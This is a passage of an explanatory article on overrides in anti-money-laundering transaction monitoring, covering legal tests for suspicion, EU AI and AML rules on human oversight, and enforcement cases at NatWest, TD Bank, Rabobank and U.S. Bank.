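People can prevent alerts by raising a threshold, exempting a customer or capping the number of alerts. Once an alert exists, they can clear it or decline to report the activity. They can also release a transfer that the bank is holding. Releasing held transfers is less common, because most payment firms monitor mainly after a payment has gone through, according to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026). The association represents such firms and argues that holding payments during investigations would unduly delay legitimate ones.

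While a British firm holds a transfer pending the National Crime Agency's answer, the compliance officer must make sure the transfer does not go ahead illegally, according to the UK government's guidance page *Nominated Officer*. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) adds that the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) must be free to discuss with the agency, on their own authority, whether to proceed.

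A person with a stake in an alert usually wants the suspicion dismissed, but overrides that raise a suspicion can also do harm. The Wolfsberg Group describes "defensive" reports, which banks file because they could not fully verify that a payment was legitimate. These reports protect the bank from its regulator and are unlikely to help the police.

The table sorts the main forms of override. "Barred" includes both crimes and breaches of what supervisors expect. The legal duties behind each entry vary by country.

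| Who | Stage | Act | Direction | Normal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | After the alert | Gets an employee to close it | Dismisses | Barred |
| Front-line employee | Before the alert | Exempts a customer or alters the customer's profile | Dismisses | Barred without independent approval |
| Front-line employee | After the alert | Closes an alert on their own customer | Dismisses | Barred |
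| Front-line employee | No alert | Refers a customer whom the system passed | Reports | Required if they suspect laundering |
| Executive | Before the alert | Caps alerts to fit the number of staff | Dismisses | Barred if staffing is the only reason |
| Executive | After the alert | Overrules a decision to report | Dismisses | Barred |
| Executive or account manager | At the payment | Releases a held transfer | Dismisses | Barred without the compliance officer's agreement |
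| Reviewer | After the alert | Clears it after examining it | Dismisses | Allowed |
| Reviewer | After the alert | Closes it unread | Dismisses | Barred |
| Reviewer | No alert | Escalates a customer with a low score | Reports | Required if they suspect laundering |
| Compliance officer | Before the alert | Raises a threshold after testing the effect | Dismisses | Allowed, with records and independent validation |
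| Compliance officer | After the alert | Decides that the facts don't justify a report | Dismisses | Allowed |
| Compliance officer | At the payment | Releases a held transfer | Dismisses | Allowed, sometimes only after asking the authorities |

Each act the table bars is a way of dismissing a suspicion. Everyone on the barred list has an obvious stake in the customer except the reviewer who closes alerts without reading them.

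### Review, tuning, appeals and switching off

A review is the examination of an alert, and an override is one possible result. The reviewer who passed Pettifer's case to an investigator reviewed the alert but did not override it.

Tuning means any change to the settings that decide what raises an alert. Lowering a threshold or adding a rule is not an override, because it doesn't stop any alerts. Raising a threshold overrides the system in bulk by stopping many alerts at once, though it may still be the right thing to do. When banks decide which monitoring routines to stop, the Wolfsberg Group wants them to use data on which routines lead to useful reports.

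The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* in June 2026. The law firm CMS summarises the draft in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. A bank that materially changes its monitoring logic would have to document the transition and validate the new version. It could let software close alerts automatically, but only where the automated analysis found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity or other material risk. CMS expected the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026. Whoever turns on automatic closing is responsible for the resulting overrides.

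In an appeal, a customer asks someone else to change a decision, and the override happens only if that person agrees. Customers can rarely appeal against an alert because they don't know it exists, although they can complain when a bank blocks a payment or closes an account. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, argues that automated detection is currently unlawful, and that any future use should come with a full right to challenge and an independent body that could see confidential information and intervene. Such a body could reverse a decision without telling the customer about a report, which an ordinary complaints desk could not easily do.

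An override sets aside some of a system's alerts and leaves the rest in place, unlike switching the whole system off. The European Commission's draft of the EU AI Act also separated the two, according to Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, listing the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in one item and a "stop" button in another. A bank may have good reason to switch off faulty software, but it still has to monitor its customers' payments another way. Switching off a single rule while the rest keep running is an override, since it removes only a particular set of alerts.

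### In the loop, on the loop and in command

An EU expert group on trustworthy AI distinguished three levels of human oversight, according to the same Pinsent Masons article. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes at every stage. With a human on the loop, people help design the system and then monitor it as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it.

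Before an alert exists, the bank needs a human in command to choose the thresholds and decide which customers the system covers. It also needs people on the loop to notice when the settings stop working.

After an alert, a human is usually in the loop, meaning that a reviewer decides each case. If software closes low-scoring alerts, reviewers are only on the loop for those alerts and can catch mistakes only by checking samples. A held transfer also needs a human in the loop, because it stays held until a person decides. Instant payments seldom allow time for this, so people can do little more than supervise the system and examine payments afterwards.

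All of these terms apply regardless of what the human stands to gain. An executive who raises thresholds to protect revenue counts as a human in command, and an account manager who closes an alert about a client counts as a human in the loop. A bank could therefore meet all of these definitions and still let people with a stake in the outcome mute its alerts.

The terms also don't guarantee that the person does much. In guidance quoted by Pinsent Masons, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the input data, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A review must not be a "token gesture". Privacy First complains that AMLA's draft doesn't require human intervention to be meaningful. According to the Electronic Money Association, the draft does have requirements on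 oversight, challenge and explainability for software that banks buy in. The complaint is therefore that it sets no standard for the quality of a review.

### Five cases

A customer deposits a $300,000 cheque, and the system raises an alert. The teller knows that the customer has just sold a house. If the teller passes this on, the override happens only when a reviewer checks the sale papers and clears the alert, which is allowed. FFIEC's examiners ask whether the employee in charge of an account can explain its unusual transactions.

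The teller isn't allowed to close the alert, even if the teller is honest and right about the sale. The customer could have bought the house with criminal money without the teller knowing, in which case the sale would be part of the laundering. A bank also can't write a rule that lets only honest tellers close alerts. The restriction does little harm because the teller's information can still reach the reviewer.

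**An account manager with a bonus** may know as much as the teller and can pass it on in the same way. In *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, written for the American Bankers Association, Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) said that the BSA officer decides when the officer thinks the bank should file a report but a business unit that knows the customer thinks it unnecessary. They noted that regulators had fined banks where a business line overruled the officer.

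CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, has a general rule on models that is slightly less restrictive for business lines. They may propose overrides, but the risk management function must review them before they take effect. Banks must not ignore an approved model's output because it fails to meet commercial expectations.

A harder case is an account manager who never touches the alert but calls the reviewer every day until the reviewer clears it. Formally, an independent person made the decision, but under the definition above, the account manager has still overridden the alert if the reviewer cleared it because of the calls. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer would have cleared the alert after reading the same facts in an unsigned note.

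Suppose a system raises 10,000 alerts a month and the reviewers can handle 6,000. An executive asks to raise the cash limit enough to remove the other 4,000. FFIEC tells examiners that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". So a backlog is a fair reason to ask whether the limit is too low, but it can't be the only justification for raising it.

The bank could have reviewers examine a random 200 of the alerts that would disappear. If two of them deserved a report, the change would lose about 40 reports a month. If none did, that would be encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 60 lost reports a month. The bank might accept that loss or hire more reviewers. The compliance officer should make the decision and record the test, since the executive has an interest in the cheaper option.

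When a reviewer clears sixty alerts a day, each clearance is an override by an independent person, so each is allowed if the reviewer examined the alert. In six productive hours, the reviewer has six minutes per alert. Nahimana and Gaba assumed 20 minutes in their staffing estimates. Six minutes may be enough for a monthly salary payment that triggers the same badly designed rule every time, but it would not be enough for Pettifer's café and the car dealer.

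If the reviewer closes alerts without reading them, nobody has judged the activity, and the alerts have lost their normal effect. The case system may show the same click and reason code as for a careful clearance. American guidance doesn't make the difference easy to see. According to NYU, a bank that chooses to record why it did not file can usually do so briefly. Examiners do sample decisions not to file, and a bank can give some of the same files to a second reviewer without showing the first reviewer's answer.

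A reviewer overrides the model by escalating a low-scoring customer's case for a report. For example, a reviewer working on another case might notice a florist who receives round sums from six unrelated companies and sends the money abroad the same day. Even if the model has given the florist one of the lowest scores in the bank, the reviewer should still escalate the case. A low score means that the account resembles accounts the bank did not report in the past, which doesn't prove that the customer is innocent.

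FFIEC treats employee referrals, like software, as a normal way to identify unusual activity. The Wolfsberg Group also wants banks to train models on cases that people found by hand, because these can help a model predict risks that the older system missed. But the reviewer needs facts about the payments, not just a dislike of the florist or of the country the money goes to.

### How far a ban could go

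A literal ban on overrides would make no sense for reviewers. If the Danish bank had reported every alarm, it would have sent about twenty times as many reports, nearly all about activity its staff had found no reason to report. The ban would also have stopped the report on the florist.

A bank can easily justify barring an account manager from closing an alert. The manager can still explain the customer's activity, so the bank loses almost no useful information. The same applies to barring an executive from cancelling a report. Someone has to set the alert thresholds, though, and every setting leaves some activity unflagged. The bank can't forbid that choice, but it can decide who makes it and require them to check what a new setting would miss.

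## Suspicion and human judgement in the law

Banks have a legal duty to report suspicions. In American and English law, an alert is not in itself a suspicion, because the duty depends on what people at the bank think, or ought to think, once they know the facts. If every alert were a suspicion, a bank would have to report everything its software flagged, and a reviewer who cleared an alert would be hiding a suspicion from the authorities. The European Union goes further by naming some decisions about customers that a computer may not make alone.

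### The American test

The test is in FinCEN's regulation for banks, 31 CFR 1020.320. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things:

- The money comes from crime, or the purpose of the transaction is to disguise money that does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, for example by splitting up cash deposits.
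- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

"Knows" and "suspects" refer to what someone at the bank actually believes, while "has reason to suspect" refers to what the bank should have concluded from the facts it had. A bank can therefore break the rule even if none of its staff suspected anything.

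When software flags Joan Pettifer's café, it shows that her deposits are unusual for her account, which satisfies only part of the third condition. The bank must also have examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation, and a filter that adds up cash deposits cannot do that. If a reviewer finds a lease for a second café that explains the deposits, the bank has no duty to report them and the reviewer may clear the alert.

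But the bank can't escape the duty by leaving the alert unopened. Its records showed flat card takings and large payments to a car dealer, and a regulator could argue that these gave the bank reason to suspect. The same argument applies if an account manager gets the alert deleted, because the facts are still in the bank's records.

### The English test

English law puts the duty to report on individual employees, so judges have had to define what counts as suspicion. The Court of Appeal did so in a criminal case, *Da Silva, R. v* (2006). Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for three people who were not working there, which went into her bank accounts. A jury convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds of crime while knowing or suspecting where they came from. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought"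 would count as suspicion, and Da Silva appealed.

The Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if she thinks there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be clear, firmly grounded or based on reasonable grounds. The court thought the trial judge's words could mislead a jury, but upheld the conviction because it had no doubt the verdict was safe. The case concerned a law from 1988, and civil courts soon applied the same definition to banks under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*.

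By this definition a suspicion is something a person thinks, so an alert is not a suspicion, though it can cause one. A reviewer who opens Pettifer's file may think for a few minutes that she is laundering money, then find the lease and stop thinking so. The Court of Appeal considered the similar case of someone who suspected but, on further thought, "honestly dismissed it from his or her mind". A judge might then have to tell the jury that only a settled suspicion counts. The court left the point open because nothing suggested that Da Silva had dismissed a suspicion in this way.

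It still gives reviewers a respectable legal basis for clearing alerts. But it doesn't help a reviewer who still suspects Pettifer and clears the alert because her account manager keeps calling, since that reviewer hasn't honestly dismissed the suspicion.

Bank employees face a stricter rule than Da Silva did. Under the 2002 Act, an employee who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and doesn't report it commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. A reviewer who sees damning facts but suspects nothing can therefore still be guilty. The law is much more lenient towards a bank that suspects a customer for poor reasons, as in the case of the businessman Jayesh Shah.

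### Shah v HSBC

According to the High Court's judgment in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), Shah lived in Zimbabwe and kept about $28 million at Crédit Agricole in Geneva. In July 2006 he moved the money to HSBC's private bank in London, explaining that someone was trying to get into his Swiss account and that he would soon want to move it back. On 20 September he asked HSBC to send it back. HSBC sent a suspicious activity report to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), a forerunner of the National Crime Agency, and asked for consent to make the transfer. It told Shah only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". SOCA consented on 2 October, and the money moved the next day.

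Meanwhile Shah had asked HSBC to pay $7,282.50 to a former employee in Zimbabwe, and HSBC held that payment too. The former employee told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Police searched Shah's home and office, and the country's central bank later seized investments worth about $307 million. Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million over the delays and its refusal to explain them. By the time of the trial, both sides accepted that his money had not come from crime.

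Shah's lawyers argued that HSBC's suspicion was irrational, mistaken, and the result of the bank's own negligence. The High Court rejected all three arguments in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009). A bank employee who suspects a customer must tell the authorities, so the judge considered it unfair to make the bank pay damages whenever the suspicion turned out to be unreasonable. He added that banks have neither the responsibility nor the expertise to investigate crime. Shah could win only by showing that HSBC had acted in bad faith, which he did not allege, so the judge dismissed his claim over the payments without a trial.

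Shah appealed, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010) that a suspicion needs no reasonable grounds. But it held that HSBC had to prove that it had been suspicious. A customer whose bank has not followed his instructions has a strong claim on its face, and the bank's only defence is that its employees were suspicious. HSBC had offered a statement from its solicitor that at least three employees had been suspicious of each payment. The court did not think this was enough to end the case and sent it to trial, where Shah's lawyers could question a witness.

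The two sides then argued over how much HSBC had to disclose. The bank had handed over internal messages with the employees' names removed, and Shah wanted more. According to *Suspicious Minds* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the Court of Appeal held that a bank must disclose enough to establish that it was suspicious when it reported. The amount required depends on the case, and one judge suggested that HSBC had already done more than it had to.

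At the 2012 trial, the High Court had to decide whose suspicion counted as the bank's. Shah's lawyers argued that it was the suspicion of the staff who ran his account. The court chose Michael Wigley, HSBC's nominated officer, because the bank had made him responsible for deciding whether to report, and he decided independently. His office received about 10,000 internal reports of suspicion a year from HSBC's British businesses and passed on about 4,500. For each of the rest, more than half the total, an independent person had lawfully decided not to report.

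Wigley gave evidence over six days and described seven reasons for suspecting the $28 million:

- Staff on the account team had suspected it, and the compliance department had agreed.
- The money had arrived and was leaving again within months, which can be a sign of layering, the practice of moving money around to hide its origin.
- Shah's explanation seemed improbable.
- It was the largest sum for which anyone had ever asked him to seek consent.
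- The bank had recorded earlier concerns about the account.
- He did not know where the money had been before Crédit Agricole.
- Shah had connections with Zimbabwe, which Wigley believed was on a list of high-risk countries.

Several of these weakened under questioning. Wigley agreed that his report to SOCA was very poorly worded. He had not known that Shah's account manager had checked the explanation with Crédit Agricole. On the day of the report, she had told a colleague by phone, "I know exactly where it comes from". Wigley accepted that if he had spoken to her, he would have known that the explanation was true.

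Macfarlanes' *Suspicious minds* (2012), another law firm's briefing, reports that the judge still dismissed Shah's whole claim. He found that Wigley was an honest witness who had been genuinely suspicious of the money and had reflected before deciding. The judge also held that a contract between a bank and its customer contains an implied term letting the bank refuse a payment while it suspects money laundering.

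The case supports keeping account managers away from the decision, since the judge looked to the officer with the authority and independence to make it. It also shows that a bank can lose account managers' information by doing this badly. Shah's account manager wanted to keep his money at HSBC and should not have been able to stop the report, but the bank needed a way for her information to reach Wigley. The judge, however, thought her telephone call suggested that she had been suspicious herself and had wanted reassurance.

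### Suspicion that starts with a computer

Shah's lawyers also argued that a suspicion generated automatically, for instance by a computer program, would not count because no human would hold it. In 2009 the High Court said this "may well be correct" but was unlikely ever to matter, because people would inevitably take part in the decision to report. The Court of Appeal found the position "less clear in theory" and thought it "almost impossible to suppose" that a report could reach the authorities without human input. HSBC had shown that people were involved, so neither court had to decide the point.

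A bank could now let one model flag Pettifer's account and a language model write the report, then have the software send it. If a British bank did this and also held up one of her payments, she could sue for breach of contract, as Shah did. The bank would have to prove at trial that it had suspected her, and it would have no one like Wigley to call as a witness. The American test would probably cause less trouble, because the facts in a bank's records can give it reason to suspect even if no employee has thought about them.

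A person who becomes suspicious because of the computer's output is in a much better position. Wigley admitted that his colleagues' suspicions had influenced him, and the judge accepted that the decision was still his own. A nominated officer could presumably give weight to a model's score in the same way. But an officer who approved 200 drafted reports in an hour would have trouble convincing a court that he had considered whether each customer might be a criminal.

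The 2009 judgment also discusses an example from Shah's lawyers, in which a bank suspects one person but reports another through a clerical error. The judge said that the bank might then never have genuinely suspected the second person. Automation could make this problem more common, since software that attaches a payment to the wrong customer could produce the same result.

One could also argue that alerts create suspicion too easily. At the large Danish bank where about 5% of alarms ended in a report, a reviewer who knew that figure could say that any unopened alert had a one in twenty chance of deserving a report. That chance is arguably more than fanciful, and *Da Silva* did not require a suspicion to target specific facts. None of the judgments discussed here deals with this argument. The best reply is that a reviewer can honestly dismiss the possibility by examining the alert and finding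 an innocent explanation. Closing the alert unread leaves the possibility open, so it is legally more dangerous as well as less useful.

### Which decisions need a person in the EU

Article 76(5) of Regulation 2024/1624, the EU rulebook that applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions (European Union, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024).

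Point (a) allows the systems to process only data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers checks on customers and the monitoring of their transactions. If Pettifer's café were in Lyon, the bank could use her deposits and what she had said about her business, but it could not add, for example, a file on her shopping habits that its marketing department had bought. Article 76(4) also prohibits the bank from using personal data processed under the regulation for commercial purposes, so an account manager could not use Pettifer's monitoring data to decide which loan to sell her.

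Point (b) requires "meaningful human intervention" for certain decisions, to make sure that they are accurate and appropriate:

- whether to start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer
- whether to carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one for a person who has no continuing relationship with the bank
- whether to increase or decrease the checks on a customer

Raising an alert, clearing one and filing a report are not on this list. Software could therefore close an alert on Pettifer's café without breaching point (b), but it could not close her account. Permanently moving Pettifer to lighter monitoring is a less certain case. Under Article 20 of the regulation, ongoing monitoring is one of the checks on a customer, so a model that made this change would probably need a person's involvement.

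The article doesn't define "meaningful". The UK data protection regulator advises that a reviewer should consider all the data and have the authority to disagree. This is a sensible guide, though it doesn't bind EU banks. Point (b) also doesn't require the person to be independent, so a bank that wants to exclude people with an interest in the decision has to find a basis for that elsewhere.

Point (c) lets the customer obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" to the financial intelligence unit. If the bank closed Pettifer's account, she could ask why and dispute the decision. She could not use this right to find out whether the bank had reported her or to have a report withdrawn. If the bank closed the account mainly because it had reported her three times, it could discuss the cash deposits but would have to leave out the reports, so its explanation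 could be unsatisfying.

The earlier paragraphs of Article 76 also protect customers. A bank may process sensitive data, such as information about religion or health, only where strictly necessary. It must tell customers that it may do so and must not make decisions that lead to discriminatory outcomes. It must also have procedures that distinguish an allegation from an investigation, a prosecution or a conviction, which matters when software searches press reports for customers' names.

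Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically closing someone's account could easily qualify, but clearing an alert on it would not. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Article 76(5) appears to provide such an authorisation. Because Article 76(5) refers to customers, while the GDPR protects individuals, Article 76(5) could also benefit a café run as a company.

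The EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The same reasoning could apply to an outside company that scores customers for laundering risk if a bank closes nearly every account scoring above 90, even when an employee carries out the closures.

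### The override power in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the best-known legal power to override a machine. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits and interpret their output. The design must also let those people override the output in a particular case and stop the system, as in the Commission's draft.

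Article 14 doesn't give this power to everyone who works with the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, a bank could assign oversight to independent reviewers and refuse it to account managers, but the Act doesn't require the bank to exclude people with a financial interest.

Commentators disagree about whether monitoring by banks is high-risk, and some monitoring is not AI under the Act. The Act's definition of AI includes a model trained on past reviews, but Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, such as the cash filters that caught Pettifer.

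Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include monitoring for money laundering. The nearest entry, in the part on essential services, covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under Recital 58, systems that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services should similarly not count as high-risk. Laundering is not the same as fraud, so the exception does not clearly cover monitoring, but monitoring does not need it because it does not assess creditworthiness. The system would fall under the creditworthiness entry if the bank also used its laundering scores to decide who gets a loan.

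Annex III also covers some AI used by or on behalf of police and other law enforcement authorities, including systems that profile people to detect crime. Banks send SARs to the authorities, but they do not seem to monitor customers on the authorities' behalf, because they monitor under their own legal duty and have no public powers. Recital 59 also excludes financial intelligence units' administrative analysis from this category, and it would be strange to treat the bank that sends a report as more of a law enforcement body than the unit that receives it.

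Under Article 6, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Transaction monitoring profiles people, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk, because the rule applies only to systems already on that list.

Recital 42 concerns a different part of the Act, the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personal characteristics. It includes nationality and place of residence among those characteristics. According to the recital, the ban does not affect tools that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of financial fraud by businesses. That example fits companies better than private customers, but monitoring normally starts from actual payments, and in most banks a person then assesses them. A model that scored customers only on nationality and address would be much closer to the ban.

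Based on the text, ordinary monitoring is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 probably does not apply to it. Even for high-risk systems, the duties have not yet started. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing Article 14. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

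For *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring*, Turksen, Benson and Adamyk (2024) interviewed bank managers and software developers in Ukraine, Estonia and Poland. They argue that every AI system needs meaningful human control, whatever its legal category, because people can adjust their aims to unfamiliar circumstances and a model with fixed objectives cannot. This is a good reason to keep reviewers who can clear or escalate alerts, but it does not support letting someone whose aim is to keep the customer override an alert.

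### What a customer may be told

In June 2025 three US federal regulators asked for ideas on preventing payment fraud, and some respondents said that banks did not know how much they could tell a customer after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and four other agencies answered with a joint statement, which leaves the law unchanged. The SAR stays secret, but a bank may discuss facts such as the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction.

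The agencies list examples of communications that would not normally reveal a SAR. A bank may tell a customer that it rejected a deposit, or restricted an account, because of suspected fraud. It may ask who sent a transfer or who will receive it. It may also warn a customer, even one who may already be taking part, about "money mule" schemes, in which people let criminals move money through their accounts. The same principle lets a bank discuss the facts with another bank.

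Pettifer's bank could tell her that her cash deposits had tripled in May and that most of the money had gone to a car dealer, and ask her why. It could not say whether it had reported her. The statement doesn't mention alerts. Telling her that software had flagged the account would not necessarily reveal a SAR, since most alerts never lead to one, but the agencies advise banks to take care and judge each conversation separately. Morrison Foerster reads the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more open with customers. The statement permits this openness but doesn't require it, so it gives American customers no right to an explanation like the one in Article 76(5).

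English law has been less generous. After a bank asks for consent to make a suspicious payment, the authorities have seven working days to refuse. If they refuse, the bank must normally wait up to another 31 days, a period that courts can now extend. Shah's lawyers complained that an innocent customer would meet an "impenetrable wall of silence". According to *An unenviable position*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the judges in the 2010 appeal held that the tipping-off offence does not automatically justify silence after those periods end. They thought Shah must at some point be entitled to know more.

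The trial judge nevertheless ruled for HSBC on this too. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's case summary, *(1) Jayesh Shah (2) Shaleetha Mahabeer v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the bank had no duty to give Shah details of its reports, and had a duty to refuse where doing so might amount to tipping off. At HSBC, Wigley decided both whether to make a report and what the bank could tell the customer afterwards. SOCA itself eventually told Shah's solicitors, in June 2007, that it was not conducting a criminal investigation into him and had not been.

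## How insiders have muted, capped or ignored alerts

Jayesh Shah's account manager could not stop HSBC's report, and the officer who made the report never learned what she knew about his money. At NatWest, another British bank, investigators accepted a relationship manager's explanations for a gold dealer's cash, and the bank reported nothing about the dealer for more than two and a half years.

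Court records and regulators' orders describe how NatWest and four American institutions dismissed or missed suspicious activity. In some cases, people with a stake in the customer influenced the outcome. In others, managers understaffed the monitoring or set it to produce fewer alerts, or the payments never reached the monitoring software. Most of the five institutions had more than one of these problems.

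### A gold dealer at NatWest

Fowler Oldfield, a company that bought and sold gold, applied for a NatWest account in 2011. The bank turned it down as too risky, then accepted it after the relationship manager argued its case. He wrote that sales would be about £15 million a year and that the bank would handle no cash. The company deposited about £365 million over five years, including about £264 million in cash, according to Cockerill (2021), the judge who sentenced the bank, in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*.

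Large cash deposits began in November 2013 and reached £1.8 million a day. Some of the money arrived in black bin bags, which tore under the weight. Staff at a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, noticed that many of the notes were Scottish and smelled musty, as if they had been stored for a long time. They set up a team to watch the deposits. The manager of the Basingstoke cash centre called it the most suspicious activity he had seen. Other branches and centres took between £12 million and £43 million but raised no concern.

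From November 2013 to June 2016, NatWest employees filed 11 internal reports of suspicion about Fowler Oldfield, and the bank's monitoring software raised 10 alerts. Neither these nor a July 2014 request for information from the National Crime Agency led to a suspicious activity report (SAR) on the company. In June 2016 the police told NatWest that they were investigating, and the bank then filed 13 SARs.

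Investigators in a separate office closed most of these alerts, and the relationship manager closed none. The investigators were formally independent reviewers, but Cockerill found that they relied too much on his explanations. They didn't ask for the customer's risk rating, and for at least part of the period they couldn't see the database where he kept his notes. The office was new, its staff were inexperienced and many left. It stressed closing alerts within 30 days, so many investigators put speed ahead of thoroughness. In the records of 19 investigations, nobody had assessed whether the manager's account of the company's new business was believable.

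The investigators would probably have asked more questions if they had read in an unsigned note that a gold dealer now had over a million pounds a day in cash. The manager may therefore have, in effect, overridden several alerts without handling any of them himself. He was not necessarily dishonest. Nobody suggested in court that the bank had broken the rules deliberately, and its barrister said the manager saw the customer often and may have come to trust it.

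NatWest's software also had faults. It recorded cash from the bank's cash centres as cheques, which were subject to weaker rules, and the bank sometimes switched those rules off because they produced too many alerts. A bulk update of customer data changed Fowler Oldfield's business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", and its risk rating fell from high to low. The bank could not say definitively how this had happened. Cockerill noted that the algorithm learned from experience, so clearing alerts made later ones less likely. Reviewers' mistakes could therefore reduce later alerts.

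NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences, the first criminal conviction of a bank under Britain's 2007 money laundering regulations. The judge started from the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield paid in during the period of the charges. She cut this by 40%, because the bank had failed to prevent laundering and had not committed it, and doubled the result to reflect the bank's culpability. She then added 15%, mainly for punishment and deterrence, and took off a third for the guilty plea:

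£287.8 million × 0.6 × 2 × 1.15 × ⅔ ≈ £264.8 million

NatWest had earned about £400,000 in fees from the account, and lost more than that on a loan to the company.

### Bribes at TD Bank

Da Ying Sze gave employees of TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, more than $57,000 in gift cards while laundering over $470 million through the bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). Sze said he gave the cards to keep employees processing his transactions. He sometimes deposited more than a million dollars of cash in a day, into accounts in other people's names. The bank filed the routine reports on large cash deposits, but more than 500 of them did not name him as the person making the deposit.

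Five other TD employees helped a second group move about $39 million to Colombia, often for a fee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD admitted, describes how they opened accounts for the group and dealt with internal controls that hindered it, including freezes on account activity. Getting a freeze lifted for a paying customer is a clear case of an override by someone with a personal stake. TD did not identify the employees' role until the authorities arrested one of them in October 2023.

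### Rabobank's list of exempt customers

Rabobank National Association was the California subsidiary of the Dutch bank Rabobank. Its branches near the Mexican border depended heavily on cash from Mexico, and the Calexico branch, two blocks from the border, performed best in its region. The bank regularly received alerts about high-risk customers and accounts that it had already reported to the authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Pleads Guilty, Pays Historic Penalty for Concealing Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2018).

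The bank responded with a "Verified List". The bank told employees that they need not review a listed customer's transactions, even if the transactions raised an alert or the customer's activity had changed dramatically since the bank "verified" it. It told compliance staff to add accounts aggressively. The list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012.

A list of this kind can be sensible if each exemption covers only the pattern that a reviewer has checked. A supermarket that banks its weekend takings every Monday may trigger the same rule each time, and a reviewer who has checked it properly learns little from checking it fifty more times. Rabobank, however, exempted the customer, whatever the customer did next. If Joan Pettifer had been on such a list, her café's deposits could have tripled in May and raised an alert that nobody had to open.

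When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, examined Rabobank NA in 2012, three executives agreed to obstruct the examination. The bank made false statements about a consultant's reports on its weaknesses, and demoted or dismissed two employees who had asked questions. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy in February 2018 and forfeited $368.7 million. The forfeiture was close to the amount of illicit money the bank had processed, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million* puts at more than $360 million.

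### Alert limits at U.S. Bank

A week later U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the country, settled a case over limits on the alerts its software could raise. From at least 2009 until 2014, it had capped the monthly number of alerts to suit the size of its staff. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes caps on the six rules, out of 22, that produced the most alerts.

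The bank knew roughly how much suspicious activity it was missing because of the caps, because it had tested them. From 2007 its investigators reviewed samples of activity just below the limits as if they were alerts. In November 2011 the compliance staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range from just over 25% to 80%.

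The share for ordinary alarms at the large Danish bank was about 5%. The two banks work under different laws and the samples differ, but if half the cases that nobody normally opens deserve a report, the limit is clearly wrong. Some employees wanted to change the limits so that staff would review more alerts. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012.

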